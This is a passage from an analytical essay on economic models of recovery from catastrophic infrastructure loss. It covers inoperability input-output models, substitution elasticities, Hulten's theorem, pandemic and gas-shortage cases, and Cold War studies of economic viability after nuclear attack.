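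Other extensions deal with uncertainty. Lian and Haimes included random short-term variation in the recovery from the start. In *A stochastic recovery model of influenza pandemic effects on interdependent workforce systems*, El Haimar and Santos (2015) added the possibility of a new shock before recovery is complete. They simulated a second wave of influenza in the Washington area between weeks 28 and 42. In week 35, inoperability in social assistance, the sector where it was highest, averaged 13% and ranged from about 4% to 20% across the simulations.

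El Haimar and Santos also mention that losses above some threshold might lead to an "irrecoverable collapse" of a sector, but their equations contain no such threshold. When the second wave ends, the ordinary dynamic model applies again and every sector returns to its earlier state. Every sector would also recover if an analyst replaced a single recovery time with a range from two months to twenty years, because every value in the range is finite. To represent a 10% chance that the grid never recovers, the analyst would have to enter that probability as an input.

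### Dependencies that change with the damage

All these versions keep the coefficients in *A\** fixed. Sellevåg warns that this is a poor approximation for large and long disruptions, which can change how systems depend on each other. Clavijo Mesa, Di Maio and Zio (2025), in *Dynamic inoperability input-output modeling of a system of systems*, let the coefficients vary. They simulated 1,000 random failures in a test power network and 1,000 in a test water network, and measured how much of the damage passed from each network to the other.

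Small failures often did not spread, because the networks had spare connections. The water treatment plant, for instance, had five power connections and stopped only if all five failed. When power was 50% inoperable, the coefficient for water's dependence on it was 0.37, and water lost 19% of its service. A conventional model with the coefficient fixed at 0.93 gave a loss of 47%. When power was 80% inoperable, both methods gave a loss of 74%.

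The coefficients for severe damage were 0.93 for water's dependence on power and 0.99 for power's dependence on water. Clavijo Mesa and colleagues point out that these are far higher than in other applications, which average mild and severe cases together. Higher coefficients slow recovery. The model takes recovery times of 14 days for water and 21 for power as inputs, but if the coefficients stayed this high throughout, power would take more than 400 days to go from 80% inoperability to 1%. Recovery is faster in the Milan model because the coefficients fall as the networks come back. It is also guaranteed, because both coefficients are below 1 at every level of damage and the four-step proof applies at each moment.

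The proof would fail if both coefficients were exactly 1, meaning that neither system could work at all without the other. If power started at 80% inoperability and water was intact, both would converge on 48% and never recover, even with positive recovery rates. Coefficients taken from the national accounts of a productive economy cannot both be 1, because two sectors that used up each other's entire output would have had nothing left for final users before the disaster. Physical systems might depend on each other that completely, but 48% would still not be a believable forecast, because a power station without cooling water doesn't run at half capacity.

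## Bottlenecks and substitution: when an input is missing

A shortage stops production only if producers can't do without the missing input. A bottleneck is a missing input that limits output however plentiful the other inputs are, such as cooling water at a power station that runs short of it. Substitution means replacing a scarce input with another input, product or method, as when a factory burns oil instead of gas. The size of the cascade in a model depends largely on how easy the modellers assume substitution to be.

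### Sharing out the electricity that is left

Suppose a storm limits electricity output in the two-sector economy to 60 units instead of 100. The power stations need 6 of those. The remaining 54 go to the fuel sector, which normally takes 40, and to final users, who normally take 50.

| How the 60 units are shared | Power stations | Fuel sector | Final users | Fuel output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal percentage cuts | 6 | 24 | 30 | 60 |
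| Industry before households | 6 | 40 | 14 | up to 100 |
| Static inoperability model | 6 | 34 | 20 | 85 |

With equal cuts, the fuel sector gets 60% of its normal electricity. It needs 0.4 units of electricity for every unit of fuel, so its output falls by 40%. If industry is supplied first, households absorb the whole shortage and fuel output need not fall, as long as someone buys the 12 units of fuel that would otherwise be left over. The inoperability model's figure of 15% reflects only lower orders for fuel.

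The first two rows assume the same technology, so the rationing rule alone explains why the loss is 40% in one and zero in the other. But cutting households' supply protects industry only until they have no electricity left to give up. In this economy, that happens when electricity output drops to 44.4 units, of which power stations use 4.4 and the fuel sector 40. Below that level, fuel output has to fall under any rationing rule.

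*Cascading Impacts of the USA--China Trade War on Global Oilseed Supply Chain* (2026) shows a similar pattern in a model of world trade. Final users' losses rise early, while the stronger cascades in output appear only at higher levels of disruption. In *Estimating the cascading global impacts of gas disruptions in Qatar* (2026), the outcome also depends on how much weight countries give to maintaining production relative to supplying final users.

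### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily producers swap one input for another. If gas rises 1% in price relative to other inputs and factories then use 0.5% less of it relative to those inputs, the elasticity is 0.5. At 0, producers use inputs in fixed proportions, as in Leontief's table. At 1, which economists call the Cobb–Douglas case, the fall in use offsets the rise in price, so the input's share of spending stays the same.

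Take an input worth 4% of costs. If a fraction *z* of the normal supply is left and all other inputs are unchanged, output as a fraction of normal is

```
y = [ 0.04 z^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.96 ]^( σ/(σ−1) )
```

where *σ* is the elasticity. As *σ* approaches 1 the formula becomes *y* = *z*^0.04, and as it approaches 0, *y* = *z*. The resulting falls in output are:

| Elasticity | 30% of the input lost | 90% of the input lost |
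|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 7.2% | 86% |
| 0 | 30% | 90% |

If the economy lost 30% of the input, an economist could hardly tell an elasticity of 1 from one of 0.5, because the two predictions differ by 0.3 percentage points. If it lost 90%, the damage would be three times as large with an elasticity of 0.5 as with 1. Moderate shortages, even well-measured ones, are therefore poor evidence about severe ones.

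At any elasticity of 1 or below, losing the input completely brings output to zero. In the Cobb–Douglas case, though, output is still at 83% of normal when 99% of the input is gone. That might be roughly right for office furniture, but it is very hard to believe for electricity.

### Why a sector's sales understate its importance

Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, once gave many economists a good reason to ignore all this. Under the theorem, when one sector of an efficient economy becomes slightly more or less productive, the percentage change in total output equals the percentage change in the sector's productivity multiplied by its sales as a share of GDP, regardless of who supplies whom. If a sector with sales worth 4% of GDP becomes 1% less productive, output falls by 0.04%. This is because the price of a product in a competitive market reflects what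 one more unit is worth to its buyers, so losing a few units costs about what they sold for.

Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, point out that, by Hulten's theorem, equally large shocks to electricity production and the retailer Walmart should do equal harm, because each has sales of roughly 4% of US GDP. They attribute this awkward result to the theorem being a first-order approximation, exact only for very small changes. As an input becomes scarcer, its price rises, and each further unit lost does more damage than the one before.

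In the example above, with an elasticity of 0.1, losing 30% of the input raises its share of spending from 4% to 51%. An estimate that keeps using the original 4% is bound to be too low. Baqaee and Farhi derive the next term of the approximation, which for an economy as simple as this one gives

```
log y ≈ λ log z + ½ λ (1 − λ)(1 − 1/σ)(log z)²
```

where *λ* is the sales share, here 0.04. When *σ* is 1 the second term vanishes, and Hulten's answer is right for shocks of any size. When *σ* is 0.1, the corrected formula gives losses of 3.6% and 64% for the two shortages, where Hulten's gives 1.4% and 9%. The full calculation gave 7.2% and 86%, so even the correction falls well short for damage on this scale.

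Their clearest historical case is the oil shocks of the 1970s. Using the observed rise in crude oil's share of sales, they estimate that the shocks cut world output by 0.61%, almost three times the 0.23% that Hulten's theorem would give. Most of the studies they draw on find short-run elasticities of substitution between inputs well below 1, and sometimes very close to zero.

How far output falls in a collapse depends partly on whether workers can change sectors. Suppose a sector becomes 90% less productive and nothing can replace its product. Total output falls by 90% if workers have to stay where they are, but by only 26% if they can all move freely, because extra people go to the damaged sector. Those extra people help only if they have something to work with, and they can't generate power in a station without turbines.

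Firms within one sector are also much easier to substitute for one another than whole sectors are. When a cement works burns down, its customers buy from another cement works. If every cement works stops at once, builders have to find something other than cement, and the elasticity of substitution between different products is much lower. So we can learn little about a simultaneous worldwide failure from the mildness of most local disasters.

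*Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) shows that the short-run loss is at most the percentage cut in the missing input multiplied by the value of all final goods that use it, directly or indirectly. Nearly all final goods depend on electricity, so losing 30% of it could reduce GDP by close to 30%, as in the bottom row of the table. Loops in the supply network, such as the one between power stations and their fuel suppliers, can raise the loss to this bound even where firms have varied sources and technologies. The loss is smaller in the medium run because the remaining supply moves to its most valuable uses.

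### Prices, rationing and critical inputs

Computable general equilibrium models use prices to allocate scarce inputs. Firms choose the cheapest mix of inputs, households spend their incomes, and a computer searches for prices at which supply equals demand in every market. A shortage raises the price of the missing input, so buyers with alternatives use less of it and the rest goes to those who will pay more. The elasticities determine how far this adjustment can go. The approach suits changes that are slow enough for people to respond to and mild enough for markets to keep working. Because markets clear in every solution, the modeller has to add any breakdown of trade or money by hand. Jehn (2026) adds in *End time economics* that these models usually take population as given, although deaths would probably be among the most important economic effects of a global catastrophe.

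Stéphane Hallegatte designed his Adaptive Regional Input-Output model, ARIO, for the period after a disaster before prices adjust. Firms in the model follow rules of thumb. They use inputs in fixed proportions, produce as much as their capacity and supplies allow, and ration their customers when they can't fill every order. They can raise output above normal capacity, but only by a limited amount and over several months. A later version adds inventories. ARIO also treats repair more realistically than the dynamic inoperability model, because destroyed buildings and machines create orders for construction and manufacturing, and capacity returns only as those industries fill them. In 2008, Hallegatte applied the model to Hurricane Katrina's damage in Louisiana and estimated that $107 billion of direct losses led to total losses of $149 billion.

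*In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) uses the steel industry to illustrate a problem with assuming fixed proportions. The industry buys restaurant meals, presumably for canteens and for entertaining clients, so in a model where every input is essential, closing restaurants stops steel production. The usual alternative, a single elasticity of substitution for all inputs, is no better, because steelmakers could then replace some of their iron with restaurant meals.

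They dealt with this by asking people who know the industries. Thirty analysts at the firm IHS Markit answered the same question about each pair of 55 industries: can production continue if this input is unavailable for two months? Inputs came out as critical, important or non-critical. Iron and energy are critical for steel, while restaurants and management consultants are not. Each day in the model, an industry's output is the lowest of three amounts:

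- what its customers have ordered
- what its available workers can make
- what its stocks of critical inputs allow

In the model, firms that cannot fill all their orders cut every customer's delivery by the same percentage. Each day, firms also order enough to close a tenth of the gap between their stocks and their target level. In the version of the model that fitted British data best, running out of an important but not critical input halves an industry's output.

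Pichler and colleagues then simulated damage to one industry at a time. An 80% cut in the capacity of repair and installation, which makes up less than half a percent of the British economy, reduced total output by about half within a month. The same cut to "other services", which make up 3% of the economy, reduced it by 6%. This is a more extreme version of the electricity and Walmart problem, and repair and installation is also the industry people would need most after a catastrophe.

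The order in which industries restart also matters. *Production networks and epidemic spreading* (2020), an earlier version of the same work, found that reopening a single sector can reduce total output when the economy is badly short of capacity. This could happen under proportional rationing because the reopened industry starts ordering scarce inputs, which leaves less for industries that more of the economy depends on.

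### Lockdown and Russian gas

In May 2020 the pandemic model forecast that British GDP would be 21.5% lower in the second quarter than at the end of 2019. The official estimate of the actual fall was 22.1%. The median forecast of banks and other institutions was 16.6%, and the Bank of England forecast a fall of 30%.

Pichler and colleagues later examined how much of their forecast's accuracy was luck by rerunning the model with thirty combinations of lockdown severity and production recipe. The original forecast had used an Italian list of essential industries, although Britain ordered far fewer businesses to close. The list worked well because many British firms, including car makers, shut without being told to. With only the closures that British law required, every recipe except the completely rigid one gave a downturn 8 to 12 percentage points too mild. With the more severe closures and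 completely rigid recipes, modelled output fell by about 50%.

Between these extremes, a harsher lockdown with more flexible production and a milder lockdown with more rigid production can give similar totals. A good forecast of GDP therefore doesn't show that the assumptions about substitution were right. Forecasting individual industries is a harder test, and the average error for those was 12 to 14 percentage points. Car production fell to just over 20% of normal, while the model predicted about 63%. Air transport fell to 3%, while the model predicted about 50%. One likely reason for the error on cars is that imported parts never run short in the model.

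The forecast is also of little use for judging recovery from destruction, because the modellers set the date on which workers could return to undamaged workplaces. They limited their simulations to six months, partly because an input that a firm can manage without for two months may become critical later. A steelworks can run for a long time without consultants, but perhaps not without someone to service its computers.

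After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germans argued over whether to stop importing Russian gas, which then made up about half of their gas imports. In March, nine economists, including Baqaee, estimated that a stop would cost between 0.5% and 3% of GDP, assuming that gas would be very difficult but not impossible to replace in the short run. Industry leaders warned of chains of shutdowns starting in chemicals, glass and steel, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on such calculations. Much of the disagreement was about whether the elasticity of substitution was small or zero, and the table above shows how much that difference matters.

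Germany never imposed the embargo, but Russia cut deliveries during the summer and stopped sending gas through its main pipeline to Germany at the end of August. Gas consumption fell by roughly a fifth. Energy-intensive industries cut production sharply, but the economy stagnated over the winter instead of collapsing. Some firms switched fuels. Others stopped making gas-intensive products such as ammonia and imported them, so their customers hardly noticed.

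This is strong evidence against fixed recipes for a shortage of that size. It is weaker support for the particular forecast, because the stop came months later than the one under debate, Germany used the time to fill its storage and find other suppliers, and the winter was mild. Above all, the ammonia and the replacement gas came from countries whose own industry was working normally. *Estimating the cascading global impacts of gas disruptions in Qatar* gives less reason for optimism about a shortage on the world market. The United States and Australia also export large amounts of liquefied gas, but neither could fill the gap immediately, and producing more gas elsewhere does not necessarily produce more helium, which Qatar also supplies. In a global catastrophic infrastructure loss, most of the options Germany used would be unavailable.

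### Food prices after a nuclear war

*Economic incentives modify agricultural impacts of nuclear war* (Hochman, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses a general equilibrium model to study a war between India and Pakistan that puts 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. It starts from crop models, which simulate how plants grow in the colder, darker weather that follows and give average production losses over five years of 13% for maize, 11% for wheat, 3% for rice and 17% for soybeans. The losses shrink once farmers and traders respond. If world trade is not disrupted, food availability falls by only a few percentage points.

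A longer draft, *Economic incentives modify agricultural impacts of a regional nuclear war* (2021), shows the mechanism most clearly. It models each crop loss as a fall in the productivity of land. Land accounts for only about 16% of the cost of growing crops, and farmers can compensate for poorer land by using more of other inputs and taking land from other crops. As a result, less than a fifth of the yield loss carries through to final output. World maize production falls by 1% in the years after the war. Fruit and vegetable production falls by more, even though the model assumes no direct damage to those crops, because farmers switch to crops whose prices have risen.

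This is close to Hulten's arithmetic. At an elasticity of 1, a 13% loss of an input worth 16% of costs would reduce output by 2.2%. The result depends on the assumption that other inputs can replace warmth and sunlight. The draft also assumes that farmers already have the seeds, knowledge and equipment to switch crops instantly and at no cost, and that nobody hoards food. Its calculations include the bombs' effect on the weather but leave out all physical destruction, such as damage to roads, ports and fertiliser plants.

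Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the short-run substitution "might be too large". They consider the crop models more reliable for the first few years and the economic model better for the longer run. Under some of their scenarios, they could not rule out a collapse of the global food system. In the published version, they add that if the war disrupts trade, for instance because exporters keep their harvests at home, the loss of food would be several times greater.

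Jehn cites a fall of 10–12% in global calories from this work, much larger than a few percentage points. In the draft, that range comes from a simpler model that covers only the maize and soybean markets and includes no trade between countries. Both figures are for the same war, and they differ mainly in how many ways of adapting the modellers allowed.

People can starve even when a market clears. Hinge, Gajewski and colleagues (2026), in *Calculating equilibrium cereal prices during a multi-year productivity shock*, found that cereal prices could rise more than tenfold even with market mechanisms reducing the shock's impact. At such prices, supply equals demand partly because poor households can no longer afford cereals.

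### Does losing 3% of industry cost 24% of output?

Equilibrium models tend to estimate output losses that are proportionally smaller than the original damage, while an approach based on past disasters estimates larger ones. An early version of *Global Industrial Disruption Following Nuclear War*, by Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger (2024), estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could destroy 3% of the world's industrial infrastructure and reduce industrial output by as much as 25%. Jehn gives the output loss as 24%. Either way, the loss of output is about eight times the loss of capacity.

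The first number comes from comparing lists of likely targets with maps of industrial sites. To get the second, the researchers collected cases ranging from major hurricanes to the Second World War, plotted the share of industry put out of action in each against the fall in industrial output, and read the value for 3% off the resulting curve. According to Jehn, some of the points were historical cases and others came from modelling studies. The modelled points are not independent evidence about amplification, because the modellers had already decided how easily firms could replace missing inputs.

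In a later version, Blouin and colleagues fit a power law to seven historical disruptions. A power law has the form

```
output loss = c × (capacity loss)^b
```

and when *b* is below 1, the first losses of capacity do disproportionate harm. To see what such a curve implies, take one that passes through the 3% and 24% point and also through total loss of both. This is an illustration, not their fitted curve. Its exponent is about 0.41, and on it a loss of just 0.1% of world capacity would cut world output by 6%. A severe earthquake in an industrial region can put that much out of action, and world output does not fall by 6% afterwards. A curve of this shape can't hold for small losses worldwide, even if it describes what happens inside a stricken region.

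The result also depends on whether the curve is applied to the whole world or only to the damaged country. Suppose the world consists of ten equal countries and one loses 30% of its industry, which is 3% of the world's. Applied to the whole world, the illustrative curve gives a 24% fall in output. Applied to the damaged country alone, it gives a 61% fall there, which is 6% of world output. Whether the true figure is nearer 6% or 24% depends on how much the other nine countries suffer from losing a supplier and a customer, which can't be determined from the curve.

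The later version partly avoids this problem by applying the relationship to each country and then adding the effects on trade. In its main scenario, Russia hits the United States with 2,030 warheads, and the researchers assume proportionally similar damage to Russia. Industrial output falls by about 58% in each country and by at least 20% worldwide. If the two countries make about a fifth of the world's industrial goods, their own losses account for roughly 12 of those 20 percentage points, and estimated trade effects account for the rest. The total leaves out financial panic, electromagnetic pulse attacks and the spread of war to other NATO countries, all of which would increase the loss. A smaller war, in which India and Pakistan each fire 85 warheads at the other's cities, reduces India's industrial output by about 5% and Pakistan's by 22%.

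Seven cases are very few for a curve that extrapolates so far beyond them, and it is hard to say which way they bias it. Countries hit by hurricanes could buy replacements from an undamaged world, which would make the curve too optimistic for a global disaster. In wartime, output also falls because of conscription, blockade and lost markets, so a curve that attributes the whole fall to destroyed factories would be too pessimistic. The US National Academies were more cautious in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). They set out four scenarios, from a single detonation to 2,000 warheads, but did not tie the social and economic impacts they describe to any one of them.

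I trust the estimate of at least 20% as a warning that nuclear war could do much more economic harm than we would expect from the number of factories destroyed, but not as a forecast.

A power law also has no term for time, so it gives the depth of a fall in output but not its duration. A 24% loss could be a deep recession, or the first stage of a longer decline if the surviving industry cannot both feed people and replace its worn-out equipment.

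## Viability: whether production can be restored before stocks run out

During the Cold War, economists at RAND, a research organisation that worked mainly for the US military, studied whether an economy could sustain itself after a nuclear attack. Winter (1963), in *Economic Viability After Thermonuclear War*, examined how survivors could use the remaining resources to support the population, maintain the capital stock (the country's buildings and machines) and meet other urgent needs. Winter counted a solution as satisfactory "only if it is permanent", so feeding people well from warehouses for a year while power stations wore out would not qualify.

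Viability in this sense is the closest concept in the economic literature to recoverability. In the dynamic inoperability model, every sector recovers whatever the damage. An economy can fail Winter's standard, however, and Winter tentatively judged how heavy an attack would make failure likely if nobody had prepared. The study calculates limits on production and does not predict what people would do. An economy is not viable if even the best use of its surviving resources cannot feed the population, but survivors may fail to organise that use even where it could feed everyone.

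Even if an economy is not viable, its collapse may not be permanent, because survivors might farm by hand and rebuild industry centuries later. If they farmed by hand forever, their economy would be viable but would never recover.

### The race against stocks

In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency of the US Congress, described what might follow a large Soviet attack on American military and economic targets. According to *The Effects of Nuclear War*, the country would enter "a race, with economic viability as the prize". Before stocks ran out, it would have to raise production enough to replace what people consumed and what wore out. If it failed, consumption would drop to the level of current production, which would probably depress production further. This downward spiral would eventually stop, but by then the United States might have returned to the economic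 equivalent of the Middle Ages.

OTA's *The Effects of Nuclear War* gives an example of the spiral in the Soviet Union after an American attack. Starving people find and eat the grain meant for next year's planting, so the next harvest is smaller and more people starve. The report warns that failing to reach viability could kill as many Soviet citizens as the attack itself.

The race comes down to simple arithmetic. Each month, people need a certain amount and produce less than that. The cumulative shortfall must not exceed the stocks they started with. Suppose that stocks cover six months of need and that production climbs steadily from 20% to 100% of need over *T* months. The shortfall starts at 80% and ends at zero, so it averages 40%:

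```
cumulative shortfall = 0.4 × T months of need
0.4 × T ≤ 6      so      T ≤ 15
```

Production therefore has to reach 100% within 15 months. The deadline moves a good deal if the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Deadline for reaching 100% |
|---|---|
| No change | 15 months |
| Production stays at 20% for the first three months | 12 months |
| Repairs use extra supplies worth 10% of need each month | 12 months |
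| Owners hide a third of the stocks | 10 months |
| People manage on 80% of normal need | almost 27 months |

Production is likely to recover only after a delay. OTA expected Soviet production to fall before it rose, because factories would use up their stored inputs and then close until their suppliers restarted. In *The Effects of Nuclear War*, it also expected the surviving US economy to decline further for some years. Six months of stocks would not last through such a decline unless people's needs also fell sharply.

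Deaths make the test easier to pass because fewer people draw on the stocks. If an attack kills a quarter of the population and spares the warehouses, six months of stocks will last eight. For this reason, OTA expected no desperate shortages at first, except of medicines, which don't store well and are made in city factories. Each essential product needs its own calculation, since a surplus of grain can't make up for a shortage of insulin.

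According to *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a Soviet strike on military targets only would not put economic viability in question, because it would create few bottlenecks.

### Producing more than production uses up

An economy that uses up everything it makes can't recover, even with large stocks. Economists call the requirement for a surplus the Hawkins–Simon condition, after a 1949 note by David Hawkins and Herbert Simon. Giorgi (2023) points out in *Proofs of the Hawkins-Simon Conditions and Other Related Topics* that mathematicians had found the condition earlier.

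In the two-sector economy of electricity and fuel, with *E* and *F* for the two outputs, there is something left over of both products only if

```
E > 0.1 E + 0.4 F      so      F < 2.25 E
F > 0.3 E + 0.2 F      so      F > 0.375 E
```

These are easy to satisfy together. Any fuel output between 0.375 and 2.25 times the electricity output will do.

Now suppose that damage doubles every input requirement. Leaking pipelines, badly adjusted boilers and lorries doing the work of railways would all push requirements up, though doubling all of them is an extreme case. The conditions become

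```
E > 0.2 E + 0.8 F      so      F < E
F > 0.6 E + 0.4 F      so      F > E
```

No combination of fuel and electricity output leaves a surplus of both, because fuel output would have to be both smaller and larger than electricity output. If each sector produces 100 units, together they use all 100 units of electricity and all 100 units of fuel. Ten times as many power stations and refineries would not help, because they would use ten times as much electricity and fuel.

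For any number of sectors, the condition is that the grid *I* − *A* from Leontief's equation has a positive determinant for its top-left entry, its top-left two-by-two block, and so on up to the whole grid. These determinants are 0.9 and 0.6 in the undamaged economy, and 0.8 and 0 after the doubling. Giorgi proves that the condition is equivalent to the largest eigenvalue of *A* being below 1. When the sectors are in proportions that make production use up the same share of every product, that share is the largest eigenvalue. Here those proportions are one to one and production uses 50 of every 100 units, so the eigenvalue is 0.5. Doubling every coefficient raises it to 1.

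An economy that can produce a surplus of every product in one combination can also supply any other combination, according to another of Giorgi's proofs. An introduction to input-output analysis from San José State University calls such an economy "viable". This sense is weaker than Winter's because it assumes that every sector can expand as far as necessary. If an attack destroyed 90% of both sectors and left the rest working normally, the coefficients would not change and the eigenvalue would still be 0.5. But the survivors might starve before they had rebuilt enough capacity, so the economy must also pass the stocks test.

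The coefficients also describe only one way of producing things. Survivors could plough with oxen if tractors take too much fuel, or burn wood instead of oil. OTA expected them to need new patterns of production that did not rely on the destroyed plants, and thought that even a few million people could sustain a reasonably modern economy under favourable circumstances. An economy that is not viable with its old methods might therefore be viable with others, probably at a lower standard of living.

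### Feeding the workers and replacing the machines

Leontief's basic table counts workers' food and heating as deliveries to final users, as if production could continue when households received nothing. It also leaves out wear on machines. Winter's definition of viability includes both workers' consumption and machine wear, and an analyst can add them to the input coefficients.

Suppose that for each unit either sector produces, its workers need 0.1 units of electricity and 0.1 of fuel to live on, and that replacing worn equipment takes another 0.05 of each. The margin then shrinks as follows:

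| What production has to cover | Share of output used up | Rise in every requirement that removes the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | 50% | 100% |
| Inputs and workers' subsistence | 70% | 43% |
| Inputs, subsistence and worn equipment | 80% | 25% |

The numbers are invented, and people need more than electricity and fuel, so a realistic table would also need sectors for at least food, steel and machinery. But in any table, adding a requirement can only narrow the margin or leave it the same.

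The remaining 20% of output has to support everyone who does not work. If a dependant needs as much as a worker, this share is enough for exactly one dependant per worker, with nothing left for rebuilding. After an attack, many people would be injured, and others would be looking after them.

Weak workers also narrow the margin. OTA expected mild radiation sickness, malnutrition and shock to make many Soviet workers less productive, and thought that many would have to do jobs they had no training for. If each worker produces half as much, the share of output needed for subsistence doubles from 20% to 40%, and the whole surplus disappears. Hunger can therefore make a viable economy unviable without further damage to its machines.

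Worn equipment is easier to ignore for a while. Suppose inputs and subsistence take 95% of output, and replacing equipment would take another 10%. If managers put off the replacements, the economy appears to have a 5% surplus and can keep running until the machines start to fail, so a survey of output two years after the disaster could easily miss the problem.

### Money, ownership and government

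Both tests assume that somebody puts the surviving resources to work. *The Effects of Nuclear War* treats this as the most serious problem. People would be reluctant to go to work if looters might empty their homes. They would also want payment, and OTA saw difficulties with every form of it: barter is inefficient, ration cards require a stronger government than the United States would probably have, and a working currency would be hard to establish. The government would need to know what had survived, but owners would hide their stocks for fear of confiscation. People would also have little reason to repair a factory if its ownership was unclear.

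The economist Jack Hirshleifer had raised the same concern much earlier, in *Some Thoughts on the Social Structure After a Bombing Disaster* (1955). He thought the social and political consequences of bombing might well outweigh the material ones, because valuable resources could go unused or fall into the wrong hands. Dresch, in *Methodology for Assessing Total Vulnerability*, likewise concluded that changes in organisation and institutions could matter more than the loss of productive capacity.

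Russia after 1917 provides some evidence. Hirshleifer's *Disaster and Recovery* describes how the Bolsheviks tried to do without markets and even money. During the civil war, industrial production fell to 20% of its pre-war level, while the area under cultivation fell only to about 70%. The economy got worse after the Bolsheviks won and could turn to closing down the remaining private trade. In mid-1921 they restored monetary exchange and allowed a good deal of private enterprise, and a substantial recovery began almost at once.

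The fields and factories were much the same just before and just after that change of policy, so a purely physical test would have given the same result both times. The war had also done a lot of damage, and we can't tell from this case how much of the lost output was due to bad organisation, but the speed of the recovery suggests that a large part was.

Hirshleifer also describes how a much smaller mistake can make an economy break down. A government facing a food shortage caps food prices. Farmers then send less food to the cities, so people leave to find it and industrial production falls. The government may then seize crops, which threatens farming as well. Moscow and Petrograd lost more than half their people between 1917 and 1920.

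American civil defence researchers were generally optimistic about physical resources but much less sure about organisation. The Office of Civil Defense's *Proceedings of the Symposium on Postattack Recovery from Nuclear War* (1967) framed the problem as whether the economy could "get up to speed" before essential supplies ran out. The speakers worked from two hypothetical attacks, one of 445 weapons and one of 800. The organisers reported that economic recovery could be fairly rapid, "provided there were no management problems", which is a large assumption after an attack with hundreds of nuclear weapons.

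Greene, Stokley and Christian (1979), in *Recovery From Nuclear Attack*, reviewed this research for the Federal Emergency Management Agency and held more than forty conferences with scientists and officials. They reported that years of work had revealed no single factor that would rule out recovery, but that there was also no way to prove the country could recover. Their agreement with the symposium is weaker support than it looks, because Greene had helped to organise the symposium.

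The lack of a single decisive obstacle is not very reassuring, because several lesser ones can add up. In the example where production uses 80% of output, a 20% rise in input requirements would reduce the surplus to 10% of output, and so would a 50% rise in workers' subsistence. Both together would eliminate the surplus.

### Hirshleifer on past recoveries

Despite these concerns about social order, Hirshleifer (1965) concluded in *Economic Recovery* that the historical record does not justify pessimism about ultimate recovery from a nuclear war, although he expected a period of privation first.

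*Disaster and Recovery*, a later survey, describes some of that record. In July and August 1943, fire-bomb raids on Hamburg destroyed about half the city's buildings and killed 40,000 people, less than 3% of those at risk. Electricity, gas and telegraph services were adequate again within a few days of the last raid. The central bank reopened on the seventh day, and the city regained 80% of its former productivity within a few months. Germany and Japan were considerable economic powers again within ten years of the war. These cases are good evidence that people and institutions can withstand more than the physical damage suggests, and that the number of destroyed buildings is a poor measure of lost production.

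They are much weaker evidence about a disaster that leaves no undamaged region to help. About half of Hamburg's survivors left the city, and around 500,000 of them moved permanently to other parts of Germany. Germany and Japan could get aid and machinery from countries whose industry was still intact after the war, above all the United States. Hirshleifer lists supplies from "outside support zones" among the factors that help recovery, and distinguishes disasters that strike one community from those that threaten a whole society.

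Hirshleifer had made this objection in 1955. During the Second World War, the national economy could support the few cities that bombing had destroyed. He seriously doubted that it could do so after hydrogen bombs had hit the hundred largest American cities, which then held 29% of the population. OTA similarly held in *The Effects of Nuclear War* that whether the country reaches viability depends largely on how well the undamaged areas perform.

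Russia is a closer precedent, because the whole society broke down. But much of its industry was idle rather than destroyed, and foreign relief fed millions of people during the famine of 1921–22. Hirshleifer also acknowledges that recovery is "by no means universal", citing ancient Crete, the Maya and the centuries after the fall of Rome, though Western Europe did eventually recover from that collapse and surpass Rome.

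In the stocks test, if aid covers a fifth of what people need, the deadline for restoring production moves from 15 months to almost 27, the same as if they could live on a fifth less. If aid covers four fifths, they never have to draw on their stocks. But in a global catastrophic infrastructure loss, few regions would have anything to send.

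## Equilibrium: why two models of nuclear attack disagreed about recovery

An economic model is in equilibrium if supply matches demand for every product in every period. Two US government-funded models show how much results can depend on this assumption. In 1973 the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) used an input-output model in equilibrium to simulate nuclear attacks on the United States, and found steady recovery from attacks of very different sizes. In 1980 a consultancy, Pugh-Roberts Associates, built a model for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in which supply and demand can remain unequal for years. *Nuclear Crash* (Sastry, Romm and Tsipis, 1987) used a version of the FEMA model at MIT to simulate an attack on the fuel supply that destroyed 8% of manufacturing capacity. More than twenty years after the attack, simulated output was still less than half its pre-attack level.

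In both models the fuel shortage eases within about two years. They disagree mainly about how much lasting harm it does in the meantime.

### Steady growth after every attack

SRI's model, which Francis Dresch and S. Baum developed for the US Army, has 15 sectors. *Studies of Postdisaster Economic Recovery* (Hill, 1987), a review for FEMA, describes how it works. The analyst enters what each survivor must consume, and the model invests the rest of output in whichever sectors will most increase total output in later years. New plant takes two years to build. Each extra dollar of annual output requires $1.50 or $2 of capital, and 5% of the capital stock wears out every year.

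A one-sector version shows why such a model tends to recover. Suppose that a dollar of output needs $2 of capital and that survivors invest 30% of what they produce. Ignoring the two-year delay,

```
growth of capital = 0.30 / 2 − 0.05 = 0.10, or 10% a year
```

This formula does not include the size of the attack. An economy cut to 60% of normal returns to normal in a little over five years, and one cut to 40% in a little under ten. The economy shrinks only if investment falls below 10% of output.

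SRI's results follow the same pattern. After attacks of between 250 and 1,250 megatons, output rose along very similar paths. Dresch and Baum reported that a heavier attack or a tighter limit on consumption moved the recovery schedule up or down "without significant distortion". They thought output would take up to a decade to return to its pre-attack level after heavy attacks, though Sastry and colleagues point out that in SRI's results output is still below that level nine years after even a 250-megaton attack.

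SRI's report described the steady recovery after the first two years as "built into the models", and defended this as realistic because firm government controls would suppress political and economic disturbances. Recovery is similarly built into the dynamic inoperability model. Sastry and colleagues doubt that a government could exercise such control after 1,250 megatons. They also object that a model designed not to stagnate is of little use to a planner who needs to know whether stagnation is possible.

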